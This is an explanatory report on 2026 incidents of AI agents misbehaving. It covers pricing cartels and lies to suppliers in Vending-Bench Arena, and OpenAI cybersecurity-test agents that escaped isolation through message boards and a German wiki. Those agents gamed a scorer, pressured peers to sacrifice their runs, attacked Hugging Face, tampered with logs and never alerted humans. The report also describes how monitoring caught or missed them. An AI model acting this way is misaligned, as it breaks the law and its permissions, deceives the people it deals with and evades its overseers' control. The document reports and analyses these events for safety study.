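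The models that formed the most cartels didn't win in June or July. One possible reason is that a seller outside a cartel can earn more than its members. If two sellers keep to $2.15 and a third, outside the cartel, charges $2.14, the third earns the same $63.36 as the defector in the example above. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation and may have profited from its rivals' cartels this way, or it may have been better at buying stock.

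### The models of September

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with newer models. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and ended with an average of $10,530. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, and xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. None of the three colluded, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three averages exceed the July winner's balance, although the new models may have made more money for reasons unrelated to cartels.

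The change is most striking for Anthropic's models. Opus 5 played six Arena games and took part in a cartel in every one, sometimes as the agent that suggested it. Opus 5.5 weighed up colluding roughly 30 times and turned the idea down each time.

Those rejections are better evidence than the four games without collusion. An agent that colluded in half of its games would still have a 1 in 16 chance of playing four without colluding, and the result also depends on the other agents in the game. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude in June but never issued any, so it might not have colluded in a group where nobody else proposed a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered colluding and decided against it, which a lack of invitations can't explain.

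The new models were dishonest in other respects. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

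A model can stop colluding with competitors but still cheat suppliers. A company that tested its purchasing agent only for price fixing would have approved all three.

### How much the setting explains

Andon Labs rewards only the final balance, and according to Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the instruction in the February test was to do "whatever it takes" to maximise it. A real company would normally also want its agent to obey the law and keep its customers. The pricing experiments showed that changing a few words in the instructions can change agents' behaviour a lot, so some of these cartels would probably disappear under different instructions. However, the instructions reward collusion only if it works and don't require it, and GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel despite having the same incentive.

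The agents also had little reason to fear punishment. They could report each other to the management, but it apparently never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol complained repeatedly, and Opus 5 still took part in cartels in every game. An agent that sees complaints ignored may reasonably conclude that the rules allow what it is doing. The Arena is therefore a poor test of how agents behave under effective supervision, though a fair one of how they behave in markets where complaints are ignored.

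The most serious objection is that the agents often knew none of it was real, so they might behave differently towards real people. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs accepts that a model can rationalise price fixing if it doesn't think its actions affect real people.

But this doesn't explain which rules the agents broke. Fable 5 colluded and lied in the simulation, yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had thought that nothing in a simulation matters, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs suggests Fable 5 avoided what was easy to detect rather than what would do the most harm, but calls this speculative and warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

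An agent can also behave better because it knows it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the simulation might contain, and once turned down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion because it thought honesty mattered more than short-term profit. Both refusals look the same in a count of cartels, but Opus 4.8 might accept the next offer if it decided that nobody was checking.

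Anthropic described Opus 5 more favourably, saying in late July that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed. This could be true even though Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game. Two sellers can fix a price without lying to each other, and a model can behave badly in one kind of test where deception is profitable and still have a low average rate across many. The claim is harder to reconcile with the broken pacts, or with Miranda's example of Opus 5 saying it had opened a box and found the wrong goods, which got it 72 free items.

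Other researchers have had little chance to check these results. elizaOS, a software project that built its own version of the test, noted in May 2026 that Andon Labs had not published runnable code for the official one. The scores on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they aren't a second measurement. Andon Labs has worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, the office shop, though it has still published unflattering results about Anthropic's models. The quotations Andon Labs published are good evidence that these agents formed cartels and planned to control their rivals' supplies, but its counts come from at most a dozen runs per model, too few to show how often the same agents would do so in another market.

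## The message board of July 2026: how isolated agents organised themselves

The sellers in Vending-Bench Arena kept breaking their agreements because each could profit at the others' expense. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had no such reason to compete, because each had its own task in a cybersecurity test and could pass without hurting the others. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a shared place to write. In less than a week, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

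*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. OpenAI gave the three investigators the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ actions and reasoning. They had AI agents do most of the reading, so many of their counts are estimates that nobody checked by hand.

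### A request for help

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, before its budget runs out. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that it had one of the impossible ones. It had noticed other agents working in parallel, so it posted a short message asking for ideas. The message gave almost no context, yet others understood it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they shared the context already, as copies of the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder doesn't seem to have realised that it had started this, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging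 at the same moment. (Some had, in fact. A smaller board already existed, but the founder didn't know about it.)

Within an hour, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, and another later confirmed that it worked. But under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any weakness other than the intended one. Agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to disqualify it.

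Most of the organised work on the board therefore aimed to fool the scorer. This was wasted effort because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the transcripts. Any agent with the right flag could have submitted it and passed. Agents couldn't easily find this out, because submitting an answer ended their run.

The investigators sorted the messages of 7 to 13 July by type:

| Type | Number | Share |
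|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as plans, assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Judging by these numbers, the board was mostly a help forum. Agents answered each other's questions, offered to review each other's work and teamed up with others that had the same task. They also warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Only about one item in twenty dealt with who should do what, but those messages had a large effect.

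### Handing over the notes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's full notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer also put PHASEONE in its name, but the published report blacks out the rest, so this section calls it "the successor".

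The handover notes saved the successor a lot of work, such as rechecking a part of the system that its predecessor had already checked. But the founder also passed on the false belief that the scorer was strict about how agents had obtained their flags. As a result, hundreds of agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. Agents in the AI Village had picked up errors from each other's notes in much the same way.

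The successor decided that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It saw too much duplicated effort on the board and began to divide up the work. In one early message, it told another agent which part of a problem it was taking and suggested that the other agent take the rest. It went on to send hundreds of assignments to named agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier.

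Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced where their work came from, and 9 of them had at some point received an assignment that originated with the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%. Even at the low end, one agent would have influenced the work of some 200 others, most of which it probably never wrote to directly.

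It had no formal authority over the other agents. OpenAI hadn't made it a manager, as Anthropic had made Seymour Cash, and it couldn't withhold pay. Its advantages were the founder's notes, a budget that let it keep working after others had stopped, and the other agents' willingness to take on jobs.

### Recruiting volunteers

Some experiments on the board could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. One series was meant to show what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. That agent had stopped running by then, so only other agents could learn from the result.

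The agent that invented this kind of experiment inspired several others, all nearly out of budget, to try it on 9 July. Interest then faded until the successor revived the project, putting a series of agents in charge of finding others with little budget left. These recruiters failed many times on 10 July. Early the next day they found a promising volunteer, and a dozen or more agents offered it suggestions, files and corrections. After submitting its task, the volunteer sent back one useful detail about the scorer.

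Recruiters sometimes pressured volunteers. One volunteer promised to take part in a different experiment, which was almost certain to make it fail its task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, said the result would save hundreds, and asked it to honour its commitment. The volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm this. A different agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. After others urged it to make the sacrifice, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

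The recruiters' argument can be written as a condition. Let p be the volunteer's chance of passing its own test, N the number of agents that would benefit, q the amount by which the experiment would raise each one's chance, and w the weight the volunteer gives to another agent's pass compared with its own. Giving up its task makes sense to the volunteer if

w × N × q > p

Suppose 300 agents would each gain one percentage point, so that N × q is 3. A volunteer with a 50% chance of passing has to value another agent's pass at least a sixth as much as its own. If it believes its chance is 1%, a three-hundredth is enough. Persuading an agent that it was already disqualified therefore made it much easier to recruit, even if it cared very little about the others. Under the scorer that OpenAI actually used, the estimates of the volunteer's own chance and of the benefit to others were both badly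 wrong. An agent that had seen the right flag could have passed by submitting it, and the research did not improve anyone's score.

Some volunteers did lose everything. One had a small budget left when another agent urged it to try an experiment that might crash it. It announced the experiment and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, a group of volunteers stopped posting at about the same time while running the same risky experiment. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours.

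At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. The agent that invented the scorer experiments prepared an ambitious one of its own, then dropped it minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated the risk to its own task at over 10%, perhaps over 20%, and the chance that the approach would help at under 5%.

The volunteers received nothing in return, unlike providers on an agent marketplace. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades on the board, such as one agent offering to run a program for another in return for the same, but these were a very small minority. They also didn't notice agents leaving the work to others and waiting for the benefits. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but many took an open job without asking whether it would.

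### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents using the same files got in each other's way, so they developed rules to prevent it. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. A "hold" was a request for others to stop while an agent finished a step, and a "veto" blocked a proposal.

In one case the rules worked fairly well. A team of agents, which referred to each other by letters, had agreed that only B could change a shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer. D had a copy but wasn't sure whether it was allowed to replace the file: "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, then announced a countdown during which the others could veto the replacement. None did, so D put its copy in place. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and left the file alone.

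Other agents followed the procedure without serving its purpose. One announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds to do so. Another found that its files had changed despite a hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

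Rules that agents make for each other can also replace the rules they were supposed to follow. During the attack, one agent found it had access to a cloud computing service. It checked whether anyone on the board had issued a hold, found none, and concluded that it was free to see what the access allowed. In this part of its reasoning, it didn't consider whether OpenAI or the owner of the service would have agreed.

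The agents also improved the board. When the main page became too crowded, one of them created a mailbox and asked others to write to it there. An earlier agent had tried the same thing and received no messages. The second attempt slowly caught on, and agents eventually sent over 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

Anyone could post under any name, which became a problem once agents were giving each other permission to act. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off something it hadn't meant to. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. The sender keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one, which lets others check that a message came from the holder of the secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

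Like an identity token on an agent marketplace, a signature showed that the same sender was writing again, but not that the sender was entitled to give orders. It also helped only if the reader checked it. One agent considered verifying a signature but didn't, and later reported that it had acted on "signed" authorisation.

### Why agents joined the attack

The founder had asked early on whether anyone could get into Hugging Face, because it had seen a dataset there that might be useful. Other agents then looked for a way in. Early on 11 July one of them found a way to extract data, a second confirmed that it worked, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The successor sent some assignments but wasn't one of the main coordinators, so the attack didn't depend on a single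 leader.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents mentioned several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
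| An assignment or agreed division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter had an assignment, which suggests that most joined because of what they read on the board, not because anyone told them to. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped that something interesting would turn up.

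OpenAI describes the motive differently, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The table is partly consistent with both accounts, since 89 of the 100 agents were also looking for solutions or earlier attempts. When the AI model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. But transcripts of earlier attempts could also show how the scorer worked, and OpenAI acknowledges that many agents kept going days after they had found their flags. Learning to trick the scorer is the better explanation for the attack, although the search for solutions better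 fits the early hours.

### One veto and no alarm

The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face wasn't part of their task. Some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had obtained illegitimately. AI agents did most of the searching for such cases and may have missed some.

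One ethical objection did change the group's behaviour. An agent that had found a way to send email considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It wasn't sure this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan because the email would be misleading and would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto came from the handle 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the way to extract data from Hugging Face and had no objection to breaking into the company's servers.

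None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found that only between three and six agents, less than half a percent, considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead. One agent posted a call for urgent containment there after it saw a secret key in some logs, reporting the security problem to the group that had probably caused it.

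This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on agents to report each other. But the test apparently gave them no obvious way to do so, so it isn't clear how many would have reported others if it had.

### What made them cooperate?

The best explanation for which agents ended up on the board is that they had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI says those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents therefore discussed at most 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), including no more than 15 of the other 700. An agent that could solve its task had little reason to ask for help. The great majority of agents probably never saw the board, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and the 1,200 that used it were at most about 6%.

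But an impossible task doesn't force an agent to cheat, since it could also give up and say why. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, and that the incident was driven mainly by agents that used an enormous amount of reasoning. The internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack was so persistent that OpenAI's own name for it mentions this. (The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.)

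Training may have made this persistence worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and that some were rewarded after doing so.

The effects of a persistent character are hard to separate from those of a large budget. If every agent had a 2% chance per hour of finding the board, 38% would have found it after one day and 77% after three days, even if they all had the same dispositions. Agents with more time could also take on bigger projects and recruit more helpers. To find out how much the model's character mattered, OpenAI would have to compare different models on the same tasks with the same budgets.

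Persistence also doesn't explain why the agents worked together. OpenAI trains some of its agents to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and believes this habit spread to situations where it hadn't allowed communication. One researcher gave Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, but their investigation didn't cover it. Such training would explain why agents so readily took jobs from strangers, since a message from another agent may have looked like a normal instruction.

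The agents may also have learned this behaviour from experience. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, when one that couldn't open a file it needed posted a request for others to upload it. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents that started the July board had been trained while an earlier board existed. If using that board had helped some of them earn rewards, training could have reinforced unauthorised communication directly. The remedy depends on the cause, because removing every illicit message board from training might not stop the behaviour if it comes from approved teamwork.

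The evidence that agents were loyal to their peers comes from what they wrote and the risks they took. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that their selflessness makes them "a scary foe". But helping the group was often in an agent's own interest, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every poisoned agent. Experiments whose results arrived only after the volunteer had stopped are better evidence of loyalty, and some agents described these as altruistic. However, many volunteers thought they had nothing to lose, and few agents named helping others as a reason for joining the attack. The behaviour of the agent that gave up a very large budget is harder to explain without some concern for the group, or at least a willingness to give in to it.

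Obedience could explain some of the same behaviour. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An agent that obeys its peers poses a different danger from one that cares about them, because a single bad coordinator, or a human impostor, could direct it.

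Tests with fewer impossible tasks would be better and might well have prevented the July incident, but they wouldn't do much for agents in ordinary work, where people often ask for things that can't be done. The exact wording of OpenAI's prompt might also have mattered, given how much small changes in instructions affected pricing agents. Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt.

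### Warning shot or familiar problem?

Cotra found the incident much more alarming than she had expected. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes her as calling it "far more severe than previous publicly documented misalignment incidents". On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode, she said it might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. In her view, these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so a later group that did try to hide might be much harder to detect. She thinks that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and that such an operation could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it.

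This forecast depends on future agents having different goals as well as being more capable. The July agents didn't do very well at achieving their own goals. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the main coordinators of the attack.

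But the group did outlast many of its members, which supports Cotra's concern. Agents left notes for successors with more time, and a later wave that found the board after 13 July copied the practice of signing messages. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, goes further than Cotra. The Peak quotes him as saying that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue operations inside OpenAI after 12 July. That is a weak claim, since the evidence is also consistent with their having set up none. But the independent investigators can't rule out such operations, because the period they studied ended on 13 July and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that.

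OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot. It attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for rewards, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company treats the problem as "mostly prosaic" and that its report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. The blog post that OpenAI published with the report does quote some. The first two patterns are familiar, and a developer can work on them one agent at a time, but the last two appear only when agents interact.

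Some writers saw little new. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that the interesting question was why this hack had got so much attention. A passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Both predate the August reports. Their view still fits the first half of the story, in which agents broke the rules to get a passing score, but it fits less well with agents that gave up their own score to help others get theirs.

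A sceptic could reply that words such as "sacrifice" and "collective" come from human writing and are weak evidence of why a model acts as it does. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, also on LessWrong, defends describing the agents in human terms. The dispute may not matter much for predicting what such a group will do. An agent that ends its own run because a recruiter tells it that hundreds will benefit is useful to the recruiter, whether or not it feels any loyalty.

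## How the agents' coordination was found

None of the agents on the July message board told a human about it. OpenAI's staff had found agents exchanging messages in May and June, but neither discovery stopped the practice. The company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and an alert about something else had started an investigation. Outside researchers later found that other OpenAI agents had also been using a public website to exchange messages.

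### Warnings before the attack

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Dubach, a blogger, gives the date on which Hugging Face cut off the intruders.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Not reported |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, but let the test continue |
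| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring | A package server that had failed under heavy use by agents | Rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Intruders in its systems | Cut off access, and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity linked to the package server | Began stopping the tests the same day |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |

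The responders who investigated the June alert traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test. They saw that the test's agents were using the package server, which supplied software they needed for their tasks, as an improvised message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

The alert may have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the messages were unexpected, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

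When the server failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Responders found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders replaced it, removed the access the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. This fixed the security flaw but didn't stop agents from looking for ways to talk to each other, and they had a new board the day after testing resumed. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

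### How OpenAI learned it was responsible

Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them when it announced the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

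The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found OpenAI's package server and the same account.

OpenAI reports no alert from the days when its agents were carrying out the attack. If they had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the company might have taken much longer to connect the attack to them. Once an alert came, about five and a half hours passed before the first steps to stop the tests, and during that time agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

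### A message board on a German wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes a separate group of agents that had been answering research questions on the web. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, OpenAI had allowed the agents to read websites but not to post anything.

The agents posted on DseWiki, an almost abandoned German site about programming that anyone could edit. The wiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents left about 18,000 posts, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The posts came from 3,700 self-given names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but the number of agents may differ because an agent can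 use more than one name.

Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so they left each other answers. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. Activity fell to zero on 22 June and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

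The researchers found the agents' coordination without help from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet, and asked Kimi K3 which kinds of sites to check. Its suggestions included old wikis, and DseWiki's edit history was public.

That history contained the posts, their times and the names the agents had given themselves, but the researchers had to infer whose agents they were. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. This was strong evidence but not proof, since anyone can choose a name and rent computers from Microsoft. OpenAI at first wouldn't say whether the agents were its own, according to TechCrunch's *Another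 swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). On 5 September it confirmed the researchers' inference by calling them "our agents".

They also inferred that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses visited the wiki. This fits their inference, but the experiment might have ended on schedule, and whatever happened in June didn't prevent the brief return in July. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it found out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), Reuters' sources say officials learned of the episode weeks before the story came out. That sounds more like August than June, although other employees could have known earlier.

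### Why OpenAI hadn't said anything

According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It considered the wiki episode a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and similar to cases it had already published. OpenAI said the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish a framework for doing so.

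Classifying incidents this way may have contributed to both failures, because agents that organise themselves can cause trouble before they do anything that looks like an ordinary break-in. In June, responders saw agents communicating and decided they didn't need to stop a test. Later, OpenAI decided it didn't need to announce that agents were writing on other people's websites.

Reuters' sources, in passages Willison quotes, say some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what agents were doing but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison doubts there was a cover-up, because it would make no sense to hide something when the evidence was on public websites.

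After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents to regulators, or two days for the most severe, while no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

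Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, told Reuters that he had found messages on at least ten sites besides the German wiki, and Fortune (2026) put the number of additional sites at 12. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more. OpenAI's statement mentions "several internet sites" without naming them, so it doesn't confirm which of these finds are genuine.

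### Six days at OpenAI

Unlike the wiki researchers, Wijk and colleagues had the agents' private reasoning when they investigated the July message board. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and they planned to spend two days at its offices. The first sets of data had too many gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR and Redwood took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol.

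For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected for signs of the break-in. Selecting transcripts this way leaves out agents that stayed away from the attack, which makes participation look more common than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main message board. Because some transcripts were in both sets, the total was about 1,300.

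The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were messages. To check how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could see a bit over 90% of it.

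Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If they averaged only a million, the whole set would be roughly a billion words and would take one person over 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with one agent directing many others. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

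These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that their examples may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. They think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

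More troublingly, the analysts may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators worried that reading about agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude itself. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlights this admission. OpenAI could have partly checked the analysts' work by running another developer's open model on its own computers, without sending the transcripts to a competitor.

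Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that other models accounted for a small part of the activity. Agents also shared some files through outside services, though those services probably carried only a small part of their communication. Some logs were unreliable because agents had tampered with them, and the investigators may have missed some cases.

### How independent was it?

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. The scope excluded the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The wiki researchers answered part of that last question nine days after the report came out.

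The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 cases, across several companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. It wanted investigators to find out what in a model's training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

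| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the work |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| A judgement on the planned fixes | Out of scope |

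Nolan quotes several critics. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for future access and have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The second objection is harder to fix than the first. More days and data would help with the scope, but an investigator who needs to be invited back still has something to lose. Still, the report contradicted OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked and told the public how many took part. OpenAI's influence is clearer in the choice of questions than in the answers. Wijk and colleagues themselves call the exercise an excellent precedent.

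### What gave the agents away

The alerts at OpenAI came from systems that many agents shared. Monitoring tools picked up network scanning, a server that stopped working and unusual account activity. Such signals can be simple. The wiki went from 20 edits in ten years to 13,000 in one week, so an observer could see that something had changed without understanding any of the edits.

A single transcript shows much less, because it contains what one agent read and wrote but not how many others acted on its message or where an assignment started. Someone who read only the transcript of the agent that asked for a missing file in May would have seen one agent with a blocked task. To trace how work passed from agent to agent in July, Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

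A single transcript can reveal that agents are using a shared message board. In July, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "There is a shared message board … We've found other agents!" Anyone who read that would have known that OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents had failed.

Network activity can show that agents are communicating without showing why. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on 27 June, and reading the agents' reasoning might have persuaded them to stop the run. Better detection wouldn't have helped that day unless it changed their decision.

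### What OpenAI has changed

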